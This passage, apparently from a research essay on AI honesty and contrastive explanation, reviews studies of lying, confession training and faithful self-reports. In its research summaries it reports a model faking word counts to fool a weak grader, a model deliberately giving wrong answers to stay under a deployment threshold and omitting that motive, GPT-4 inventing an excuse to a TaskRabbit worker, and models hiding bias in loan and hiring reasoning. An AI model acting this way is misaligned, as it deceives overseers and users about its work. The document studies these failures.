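In some scenarios, it is also debatable whether the model is asserting anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates an automated detector on MASK. On one type of scenario, the detector flagged as lies 13 responses that the reference judge did not consider lies. In 11 of them, the model had continued a user's draft that already contained the false claim, such as that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector treated extending the claim as asserting it, while the judge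 did not treat it as a commitment to the claim. On Stokke's account, too, saying something isn't enough for assertion. A person who sarcastically calls a film great says that it was great but doesn't assert it. A ghostwriter's position is less clear, because readers of the finished text will take its claims seriously.

#### Beliefs about reasons

MASK tests beliefs about the world, and its method is harder to apply to motives. A model can recall the poverty rate in any conversation, but its reason for a choice may leave no trace outside the conversation in which it made that choice. Researchers could show the model the transcript and ask again without pressure, but it might interpret the transcript as an outsider would. A comment in the discussion of *Why did my model do that* raises this problem for OpenAI's o3, suggesting that it might also produce deceptive-looking reasoning about another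 model's transcript if researchers told it the transcript was its own. The comment concludes that confusion about what the user wanted could explain o3's behaviour in the experiment, but that the evidence is far from conclusive.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides some evidence that false self-descriptions often reflect ignorance. When researchers described a situation and asked models how they would behave, the answers correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.04. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. To check whether they were hiding what they knew, the researchers tried a list experiment, in which a respondent says only *how many* statements on a list are true of it and so never has to admit to any particular one. This didn't reveal hidden knowledge, but asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement. The models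 may therefore have had a flattering view of themselves, or may have learned to deny wrongdoing without drawing on any view of themselves, and neither would be a lie.

### Training models to confess

If a model does know what it did wrong, developers can try to reward it for admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the reward for its main answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%.

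In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it would have to approximate. It then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted them. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. When it added the labels, the model seems to have doubted the counts without being sure they were wrong. Whether the labels were lies therefore depends partly on whether a liar must think her statement false or merely not think it true, and Viebahn notes that philosophers disagree about this.

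The model used the labels to fool a weak grader that couldn't count well. As training continued, it fooled that grader more often in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly 100% of the failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and supporting it with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent false story. It also reports that almost all the remaining missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. These missed confessions are closer to confabulation than to lying.

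In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions from before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said outright that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. This suggests that the training made confessions more definite and thorough, but it is weaker evidence that the training led the model to confess honestly where it would otherwise have lied.

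In one test in the follow-up, the model read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Training appeared to make its confessions worse. When Barak and colleagues read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

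The confession format helps explain this omission. The model has to say whether its answer met certain objectives, and "I submitted incorrect answers" is a true reply to that question but would be a poor reply to "Why did you give wrong answers rather than right ones?" Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly when answering the questions people ask, but not about those they didn't think of. They also tested whether confessions help a second model detect influences such as hints and biases. In many cases, the second model did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

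Other training methods target hidden motives more directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes also led them to admit hidden objectives. The paper's own method puts an honest persona in an add-on that researchers switch off while the model produces its main answer, so training the persona can't change the model's normal behavior.

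### Can a model lie without beliefs or intentions?

Language models may be unable to lie, if they have no beliefs to contradict and mean nothing by their words. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this debate and adopt a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure, provided that it answers related questions consistently. This resembles Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, and it defines lying by observable patterns. A model lies in this thin sense when it asserts one thing while information to the contrary guides its answers elsewhere.

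The thin sense still separates cases that need different remedies. GPT-4 planned its excuse to the TaskRabbit worker, so a better understanding of its own reasons wouldn't have made it more honest. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but there is no sign that it knew how it had really found the answer. Rewarding candour wouldn't help a model that lacks that knowledge.

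A stand-in for intention is harder to find. Viebahn's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it still requires the speaker to intend to communicate the false claim. GPT-4's written plan to make up an excuse, followed by the excuse, is a reasonable stand-in for such an intention. A typical MASK scenario provides weaker evidence of one, because the prompt supplies the motive for the falsehood. If a user asks for a dishonest press statement and the model writes one, the model's score may reflect obedience more than any aim of its own.

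If models only imitate lying, as a sceptic can still insist, then they only imitate honest reporting too, and users still need to know which kind of report they have received. The objection also doesn't excuse the people involved. If a travel company tells its assistant to hide the real reason for choosing an airline, the company deceives its customers whether or not the assistant can lie.

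## Which alternatives should count, and who should choose them?

The travel assistant's reply "You need to be there by noon" was a confabulation or a lie because the user had asked why it chose airline A over airline B. If she had asked why it booked a flight rather than the train, the same reply would have been honest and correct. Most reasons explain a choice over some alternatives but not others, so a company that picks the alternatives after reading its model's reports can pass nearly all of them, and a critic who does the same can fail nearly all of them.

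Contrastivists in ethics face the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they have to say what determines the contrast class when nobody mentions one, or critics can accuse them of choosing whichever class gives the result they want. In its example about obligation, you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work if the only alternative is to burn it down with her inside. The encyclopedia replies that in any ordinary situation you could also stay at home or take her some cookies, so the bare claim that you ought to burn down her house is false. But this reply works only if something other than the speaker's wishes determines which options are relevant.

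The encyclopedia mentions several things that could determine which alternatives count: the question under discussion, the speaker's intention, the situation of whoever assesses the claim, and the situation of whoever the claim is about. A model explaining itself is both the speaker and the subject, so relying on the speaker's intention or the subject's situation would let the model help set the standard for its own report.

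### Suspending judgement

Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher behind the birthday cake example, argues that no rule correctly picks out the relevant class of alternatives. In one example, an alcoholic called Al drinks whisky at eight o'clock one evening. Al may have been free to drink whisky rather than wine, and to drink at eight rather than nine, but not to drink whisky rather than a soft drink. If no alternative is specified, Sinnott-Armstrong would suspend judgement about whether Al drank freely, because he thinks that none of these contrasts is *the* relevant one. If faithfulness works the same way, we can judge whether a report explains why a model answered Sydney rather than Auckland, but we can't judge whether the report is faithful without specifying an alternative.

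The encyclopedia replies that the question under discussion in a conversation supplies the alternatives, and that linguists have independent reasons to think conversations have such a question. It offers this as grounds for optimism, not as a refutation. The reply helps less with a chain of thought, which a model often writes when nobody has asked for its reasons.

Evaluators don't need to refute Sinnott-Armstrong, though, because his scepticism doesn't affect claims that state their alternatives. It is a reason to state them. And even if no contrast is relevant in general, some are relevant to a particular purpose. A bank that wants to know whether its model discriminates by religion has to ask why the model refused one applicant rather than a similar applicant of another religion. The applicant may only want to know what would have got her the loan. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, no single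 faithfulness score can serve every purpose.

### What people take a why-question to mean

To find out how listeners infer an unstated foil, Besch and Gerstenberg showed 200 people 15 short stories, variations on five scenarios. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would cool the room better than an open window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

About 50 people chose which of three questions the questioner meant, such as "Why did Sally open the window rather than turn on the air conditioning?" A second group read only the beginning of the story and said what could happen next. Two more groups learned what Sally did, and one said which alternative was closest to it while the other said what could have happened instead.

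Answers about what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil (0.82), followed by answers about closeness (0.62) and about what could happen next (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer the foil by considering what the questioner would find surprising after learning the outcome. Before anyone acts, readers may expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once they know that Sally opened the window, the natural contrast is with Sally turning on the air conditioning.

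Asking what could have happened instead is close to asking for a foil, so the similarity of the two questions may explain part of the correlation. The questioners were also fictional, so the study shows which foils listeners tend to choose, but not how often they correctly guess what a real person meant.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling 50 answers per question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, about the same as random guessing. The models' judgments of what could have happened instead also predicted their choice of foil less well than people's did, accounting for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 3% in Qwen's, compared with 67% in people's.

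Besch and Gerstenberg therefore suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil. They also suggest, but didn't test, that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent explanation. A model with this tendency would keep answering whichever question is easier.

### Foils as what someone should have done

People often ask "why?" when they have a complaint. In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa bases a theory of explanation on psychologists' research into "accounts", which people give to protect their standing when someone questions their conduct. For example, John leaves the dishes dirty, and his roommate Tim asks him why. Tim is comparing what John did with what he could and should have done, such as washing the dishes or asking to swap chores. John can admit fault, offer an excuse (he was too busy), justify himself (the roommates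 agreed he would wash up only every other week) or deny that he has anything to explain.

Khalifa thinks scientific questions work in the same way. If the earth moves, the stars should appear to shift, so Copernicus's critics asked why they looked fixed. On this view, a foil has to be something one could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. That excludes nonsensical contrasts, such as why 2 + 2 = 4 rather than London being in Asia.

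This partly fits Besch and Gerstenberg's finding, because surprises and misdeeds both violate expectations. But what we expect people to do can differ from what we think they ought to do, as when Sally surprises us by opening the window but breaks no rule.

Khalifa denies that the person who asks for an explanation has the final say on whether it succeeds. Otherwise, an implausible explanation would succeed whenever an astrologer asked for and accepted it. Khalifa proposes instead that a successful explanation is one that would survive the objections of a well-functioning community, which has public standards and responds to criticism. This test applies to answers rather than foils, but Khalifa also thinks that a community's background beliefs help determine which foils are reasonable.

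Asking why a model didn't do what it should have done has a drawback for self-reports. The question is a complaint, so it invites a justification, and a good justification need not be the speaker's motive. A man who vacuums early to annoy his neighbour may be able to justify it on other grounds. Similarly, a model that has learned to satisfy complaints may give whatever reason best excuses its output. Proper conduct can supply the alternative, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the stated reason affected the output.

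### How American courts test an employer's reason

American courts regularly have to decide whether the respectable reason an employer gives was its real one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out a procedure that courts still use. Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at McDonnell Douglas in a general layoff. He protested that the company discriminated by race, and joined other activists in using their cars to block the roads to its plant, a tactic called a "stall-in". When the company later advertised for mechanics, he applied. It rejected him, citing his part in illegal protests.

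Under the Court's procedure, a job applicant like Green first shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified, and that the employer rejected him but kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. The applicant can then show that this reason was a pretext. The Court accepted the stall-in as a legitimate reason but held that Green must have the chance to challenge it. Evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something of "comparable seriousness" would be especially relevant.

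The stall-in is a good answer to "Why did the company reject Green rather than hire him?" But suppose the company had rehired a white worker after an equally serious offence. The stall-in wouldn't explain why the company treated the two men differently. It would fail Lipton's difference condition, even if the company sincerely disapproved of what Green did.

The employee proposes a comparator, but the court decides whether the two cases are alike. This prevents the employer from insisting on an easier comparison and the employee from relying on someone who did nothing wrong.

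Courts disagree about how similar the compared cases must be. In *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District* (2026), the district had fired a teacher after six students complained that he had made racially insensitive remarks. He alleged bias against his Mexican American ancestry. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him because he couldn't identify a colleague of a different background whom the district had treated better under "nearly identical circumstances".

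Bravo argued that a 2025 Supreme Court decision had abolished this requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), that decision stopped courts from demanding stronger evidence from employees in a majority group. The Fifth Circuit held that employees still need a comparator after the decision, but acknowledged that the Eleventh Circuit lets them proceed without one. The Supreme Court declined to hear Bravo's case in November 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*.

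In 1973, the Supreme Court treated comparators as one kind of evidence among several, alongside the company's earlier treatment of Green and statistics about its workforce. The Fifth Circuit requires them before a case based on this kind of circumstantial evidence can go to trial. An employer that gave a false reason can then avoid trial only because nobody else was ever in the same position.

### Swapping the applicant

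A researcher testing a model can create the missing comparison by submitting the same application under a different name. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with real résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompts also warned against discrimination, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never cited either as a factor.

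Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests features that might matter, without seeing how the tested model responds to them. The system then writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature, and the tested model decides on both. A feature counts as an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

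- Changing it shifts decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one study, seven models made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two of the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model refused one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. The debts may help explain why it refused the first application rather than approving it, but not why it treated the two applications differently.

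A single changed decision doesn't prove that religion was the reason in that case, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 60 decisions change in favour of the minority religion and 23 change in favour of the majority. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, but chance may account for many of the 83 changes. Such an experiment is better evidence about a model's reports as a group than about any one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly cautioned in 1973 that general statistics may not settle an individual hiring decision.

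Under the second condition, a model also gets credit for mentioning a feature only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' backgrounds, but in the loan task it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If an applicant's background did change the decision, calling it irrelevant is a worse explanation than silence of why the model treated two applicants differently. However, many features that influenced other models had no significant effect on Grok, and in those cases the disclaimer may be true.

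#### What a swap changes

A swap can change more than the researcher intends. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated salaries, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. But the versions also differed in wording. For example, a woman might be described as a "people manager" and a man as a "technical lead".

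Keita and colleagues then gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording and tested four of the models. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Someone who saw only the first comparison could have attributed the whole effect to the applicants' gender, when part of it came from the descriptions.

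Even the direction of the bias varies. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models and found that hiring bias had reversed direction between older and newer generations. Results also depend on how researchers signal a person's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that conclusions based on different signals disagreed 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. A single swap is therefore weak evidence that a model's reported reasons are honest.

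### Four ways to choose the foil

An invented case shows how much the choice of alternative can matter. A bank's model can approve a loan, refuse it or refer it to a loan officer. It refuses Amina's application and tells her that her debts are too high. Her debts did rule out approval, but on their own they would have led to a referral, as the bank's policy requires. The model refused her application instead of referring it because of her religion. Referral was its second most likely output.

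| Rule | Foil | Do her debts explain the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| What the asker has in mind | Approval, because Amina asks why she didn't get the loan | Yes |
| Expected behaviour | Referral | No |
| Next most likely output | Referral | No |
| Several foils fixed in advance | Approval, referral, and the model's decision on the same application from someone of another religion | Yes for approval, no for the other two |

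Using the asker's foil gives Amina an answer to her own question. If she states the foil, the bank can't substitute an easier one. But she may not know that the model can refer applications, and she is unlikely to ask about her religion unless she already suspects bias. If she asks only "Why?", the bank can later claim that she was asking about approval. The rule also offers little protection when the bank's own tester asks the questions, because the tester can choose convenient ones.

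The expected behaviour is harder for a model to manipulate, because the standard comes from outside the model. The bank can do so more easily, because it writes the policy and could make the policy vague. If the policy treated religions differently, discrimination would be the expected behaviour. This rule is therefore safest when someone other than the model or the bank sets the standard, as in discrimination law. The rule also gives no guidance for a choice between lasagna and risotto, where neither dish is the proper one.

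Using the next most likely output as the alternative gives a tester less room to choose a favourite, because that output is identified by measurement. It is also the answer the model came closest to giving, as Canberra was when the hint led the model to answer Sydney. But the result depends on how the tester groups the outputs. If "refuse" and "decline" count as different outputs, the runner-up may be the same decision in other words. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) shows how sensitive such measurements can be. Swapping a person's gender changed 1% to 3.5% of models' decisions, and the size of the models' preferences depended on the wording and on whether the researchers used probabilities or only top answers.

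A model's second choice can also reflect the same bias as its first. Suppose a careers assistant advises a woman to apply for a junior analyst job, with office administrator a close second. The assistant may have ruled out a senior post because of her sex, even if her sex didn't affect its choice between these two jobs. A test that compares only the top two outputs would miss that bias.

Fixing several foils in advance resists manipulation best, because nobody can choose a flattering or damning comparison after reading the report. If the evaluator also lists the results separately, a pass on one foil can't hide a failure on another. But a bank that writes its own list could leave out religion, so someone independent should write it. For a decision like Amina's, the list should include any foil the asker states, the expected behaviour, the closest rival, and matched applications that vary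 each legally protected trait. Researchers should signal each trait in several ways in these applications.

The more alternatives a model is tested on, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. To correct for this, Arcuschin and colleagues divide their 5% significance threshold by the number of features they test. With 50 features, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.1%. This stricter threshold makes the test miss some small but real effects.

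Some of the alternatives should be kept private, because developers could train a model to do well on a public list, or the model might recognise the test. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models' decisions shifted when they had to work out a person's gender and race from a puzzle instead of reading them directly. The shift remained when the researchers counted only the puzzles that models had solved correctly. An evaluator could record the private alternatives with a third party before the test and reveal them afterwards.

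The legal procedure suggests one exception to fixing every foil in advance. Green could look for comparators after hearing the company's reason, and a model's critics should be able to do the same, because a reason often suggests the comparison that would test it. If the bank's model gives Amina's debts as its reason, the obvious next step is to check how it treats other people with the same debts. The evaluator should still decide beforehand what makes two cases comparable, and the bank shouldn't be allowed to substitute an easier foil.

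## Does a contrastive standard add anything to ordinary causal tests?

Listing foils, matching applications and keeping some comparisons private is a lot of work, and a sceptic could say that experimenters already do everything that matters. On this view, "foil" is just a new name for the control condition. Finding out whether something had an effect always requires comparing two cases. If researchers delete a hint from a prompt, for example, their baseline is the prompt without the hint.

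Philosophers of causation give the sceptic some support. *Farewell to Binary Causation* (Hitchcock 1996) observes that most theories of causation compare a case where the supposed cause is present with one where it is absent, and differ over exactly what to compare. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a philosophy talk, argues that contrasts solve the harder puzzles about causation only if we can say which contrasts are admissible. It adds that the context of a causal claim determines which ones are, and that the contrasts are redundant once we know the context.

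### The baselines in existing tests

Tests that alter a chain of thought all compare the result with a baseline. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the chains of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways. They cut chains short or inserted a mistake, then compared the model's new answer with its answer after the original chain. They also reworded chains and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the originals. Finally, they replaced chains with rows of dots and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy without a chain.

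In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the chain's result became 6%, which wasn't an option, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the chain. On algebra problems like this one, having a chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time.

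The choice of alteration affected the results. On all eight sets of questions, the chains appeared more influential when Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes than when they cut the chains short. On MMLU, for example, the score was 0.21 for inserted mistakes and 0.12 for shortened chains, where zero means the alterations never changed the answer.

A mistake in the text doesn't remove what the model knows, so the model may work out the correct step again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, instead try to erase the content of a step from the model itself. They adjust the model until it finds that step less likely, and check that it still answers other questions as before. Then they ask the original question again, without letting the model write a chain. Their baseline is the same model before the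 erasure. They calculate two scores:

- hard score for a chain = 1 if erasing any one step changes the answer, and 0 otherwise
- soft score for a step = probability of the original answer before erasing the step − its probability afterwards.

Erasing a reasoning step and inserting a mistake can give very different results. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, erasing a step changed 40% of the answers and inserting a mistake changed 16%. For Phi-3, a small model, on general-knowledge questions, the figures were 22% and 50%. Tutek and colleagues treat the share of answers changed by erasure as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the erasure may fail or the model may have another route to the same answer.

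Other tests alter the question instead of the chain. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a language model to list the concepts in a question, such as two people's ages, and to write versions in which one concept is different or missing. They then compare two quantities:

- effect of a concept = average difference between the model's answers to the original question and its answers to the altered versions
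- implied effect = how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence.

They measure the difference between answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives each answer as often in one case as in the other. An explanation's faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities across all the concepts in the question.

The sceptic is therefore right that every test has a baseline, but the baselines differ a great deal.

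| Test | What the researchers compare | What counts as an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question with and without the hint | A switch to the hinted answer |
| Cutting the chain short | Whole chain and part of it | Any change of answer |
| Inserting a mistake | Original chain and altered chain | Any change of answer |
| Unlearning | Model before and after erasing a step | Any change of answer |
| Concept effect | Original question and altered versions | Any shift in how often the model gives each answer |

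Only the hint test specifies which answer the model must move to. The other tests detect that something affected the model's answer, but don't record which answer it favoured over which alternative.

### Causes and effects both have alternatives

Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, uses an example from Hitchcock to show why the alternatives to both the cause and the effect matter. A railway switch has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station, and "express" brings it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. That setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but not if the alternative was "express". Setting the switch to "local" rather than "express" did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

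Schaffer therefore treats a causal claim as having four parts. Roughly, c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\* if e\* would have happened had c\* happened. Van Fraassen's examples, such as the other fruits Adam could have eaten, involve alternatives to the effect. Other examples involve alternatives to the cause, such as that Socrates died because he drank hemlock rather than wine, but not because he drank it at dusk rather than at dawn. Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996) found that philosophers had studied the two kinds of contrast almost entirely separately, and offered a single account of both.

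One of Matton and colleagues' questions shows what an experimenter can miss by ignoring this. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven. When asked who is generally incompetent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Their explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions and hardly ever mentioned wealth.

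When Matton and colleagues removed any mention of wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. The first result suggests that mentioning wealth at all made the models cautious, perhaps because of safety training. The second suggests that GPT-3.5 judged the same behaviour differently in rich and poor men. An overseer might welcome the caution but object to the bias, and a single figure for the effect of wealth wouldn't distinguish the two.

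Matton and colleagues found this by examining each change separately, which any careful experimenter could do without drawing on philosophy. But their overall score doesn't reflect the distinction. GPT-3.5 scored highest on this set of questions, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Yet its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, and the researchers suggest that hiding bias may be the more harmful failing.

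Specifying the alternatives also resolves an apparent conflict between tests. Many of the chains that failed Zaman and Srivastava's hint test passed the unlearning test. In the unlearning test, the hint is in the question both before and after the erasure, so a pass shows that a step in the chain mattered with the hint present. Any change from the hinted answer counts as a pass, even if the model doesn't return to its original answer. A chain can therefore pass without explaining why the model preferred the hinted answer to its original one.

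Self-reports have implied alternatives too, and these may not match the test's. Suppose a model says it suggested a cheese lasagna because the guests are vegetarian. Most readers would take this to mean that it chose lasagna rather than duck because the guests are vegetarian rather than meat-eaters. If a tester changes "vegetarian" to "vegan" and the model suggests bean stew, the result shows that the guests' diet affects the menu, but not that it explains the choice of lasagna over duck. Schaffer thinks the question under discussion can supply the one contrast that a claim about knowledge needs. Causal claims need two, and he finds no obvious general way to recover them from context. So the argument that context makes contrasts redundant doesn't much help someone grading a self-report, who often can't identify the contrasts from context.

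### Miller's definition applied to a bee

Miller gives a precise definition of a contrastive cause. He starts with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for calculating some of them from others. Within such a model, he uses the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Setting X to the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- X has the value x and the outcome occurs.
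- Giving X some other value, while holding a suitable set of other variables at their actual values, would prevent the outcome.
- X contains no unnecessary variables.

A contrastive cause is a pair of settings, X = x and X = y. The pair explains why P happened rather than Q if it meets five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q didn't happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y would be at least part of an actual cause of Q.
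4. The two settings have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Miller's fourth condition is his version of Lipton's difference condition. He illustrates the definition with a simple program that classifies small creatures by matching five features against a table. If the features don't match any row exactly, the program returns "unknown".

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
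|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "bee" and reports that it did so because the creature has six legs. An ordinary causal test supports the report, because changing six legs to five changes the label to "unknown". But the legs fail the fourth condition as an answer to "Why bee rather than fly?", since a fly also has six legs. The only pairs that qualify are a stinger rather than none and four wings rather than two. The legs are a good answer to "Why bee rather than spider?"

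Testing one feature at a time wouldn't reveal this. Changing any single feature of the bee gives "unknown", so all five features look equally important. The label changes to "fly" only if the experimenter removes the stinger and two of the wings together. An experimenter who had never heard of foils might try that, but only if she already wanted to know what separates bees from flies.

The sceptic is right that contrastive causes are not a new kind of cause. One of Miller's own theorems shows that, if we assume the program can answer only "bee" or "fly", the *ordinary* causes of "bee" are exactly the features that appear in the contrastive causes. But this result depends on ruling out every other label, and the tester needs the foil to know which labels to rule out.

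Miller also separates "rather than" questions from "but" questions, such as "Why did the program say 'bee' for this picture but 'fly' for that one?" In a "but" question, both outcomes happened. A hint test raises the "but" question "Why did the model answer B with the hint but A without it?", and the hint must be part of the answer. "Why B rather than A?" is broader and can have further answers, such as an ambiguous word that also favoured B. A report that mentions only the ambiguity may name a contrastive cause, but it omits the hint, which the test identified as a cause.

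The definition is seriously limited as a tool for grading language models because Miller assumes that whoever gives the explanation already knows the causal model. Nobody has a complete causal model of a large language model, so graders still need experiments to find the causes. The definition can only help them choose experiments and interpret the results.

### Does an overseer need to know everything?

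A different objection is that contrastive scoring is too lenient. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful explanation must disclose all the relevant causes of a conclusion. They distinguish this from a *causal* chain of thought, whose steps affect the answer but may leave out other influences. Passing the mistake or unlearning test shows only that a chain is causal. A report that is true against one foil can also omit other causes, as when the bank's model truthfully tells Amina that her debts ruled out approval.

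Barez and colleagues accept a chain of thought that gives enough insight into the model's reasoning "for a particular task", even if it doesn't describe every internal computation. This makes their demand reasonable, but someone must then decide which influences are relevant to the task. One way to decide is to state the foils. An explanation could then be complete with respect to approval, referral and an applicant of another religion, even though it omits thousands of other influences.

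But overseers may not know what to put on the list. One solution is to ask why the model did this *rather than behaving as intended*, which uses a single broad foil. Schaffer discusses theories in which causes and effects are departures from a system's normal or default behaviour, and an overseer could treat the intended behaviour as the default. This foil covers influences that nobody anticipated. For example, Gemma-3-27B made a mistake about some code because of the variable names "max" and "min". No evaluator would have thought to list those names, but they would be part of the answer to this question.

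The broad foil fails when a model does the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant whose debts justify refusal, but would have refused him without the debts because of his religion. Refusal was the intended output, so there is no departure to explain. Deleting his religion from the application wouldn't change the decision either, because the model would still refuse him for his debts. Yet the overseer needs to know about the religious bias before the model assesses someone with no debts. Barez and colleagues describe similar redundancy inside models, which can reach an answer by several routes at once. When researchers block one route, another takes over.

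To cover such cases, "behaving as intended" has to include *how* the model decides. Miller's framework allows this, since a "but" question can concern two models that give the same output by different rules. The overseer would compare the actual model with one that considers only debts and other legitimate factors. The two differ in the religious rule, even though both refuse the applicant. But someone has to specify which influences the bank permits, and test the model on applicants whose debts are low enough for their religion to make a visible difference.

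The broad foil therefore resolves much of the objection, but only if there is a detailed account of the intended process. Without one, an overseer should still ask the model for everything that influenced it, including influences that didn't change the output. The overseer can then use specific foils to identify which omissions matter most.

### Random answers and unreliable edits

Because a model's answers vary between runs, testers have to compare how often it gives each answer over many runs. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of each question, and cost limited them to 30 questions per dataset. At that rate, testing two alternatives for each of ten concepts in a question takes 1,050 responses across 21 versions, including the original. Even then, if the model gives an answer about half the time, a difference of up to 20 percentage points between two versions could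 easily be due to chance. Matton and colleagues get more precise estimates by assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size across the dataset, but this makes their results less specific to each question.

Some extra foils take more work to test than others. A tester who has already recorded how often the model gives each answer can compare B with A, C and D without running the model again. Alternatives to the *cause*, such as a different religion or a different hint, require new prompts and new runs. Rare answers also require many runs, because an answer the model gives 2% of the time appears only about once in 50 responses. Unlearning takes even more work, since Tutek and colleagues have to modify the model separately for each step of each chain. It also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their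 leading models.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that current faithfulness metrics don't suit self-explanations at all. They point out that models' answers vary between runs and are sensitive to details such as a comma, and that merely asking for an explanation can affect a model's accuracy. They also doubt that deleting words reliably measures those words' influence. Models sometimes still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling, and unnatural edits can make models refuse to answer.

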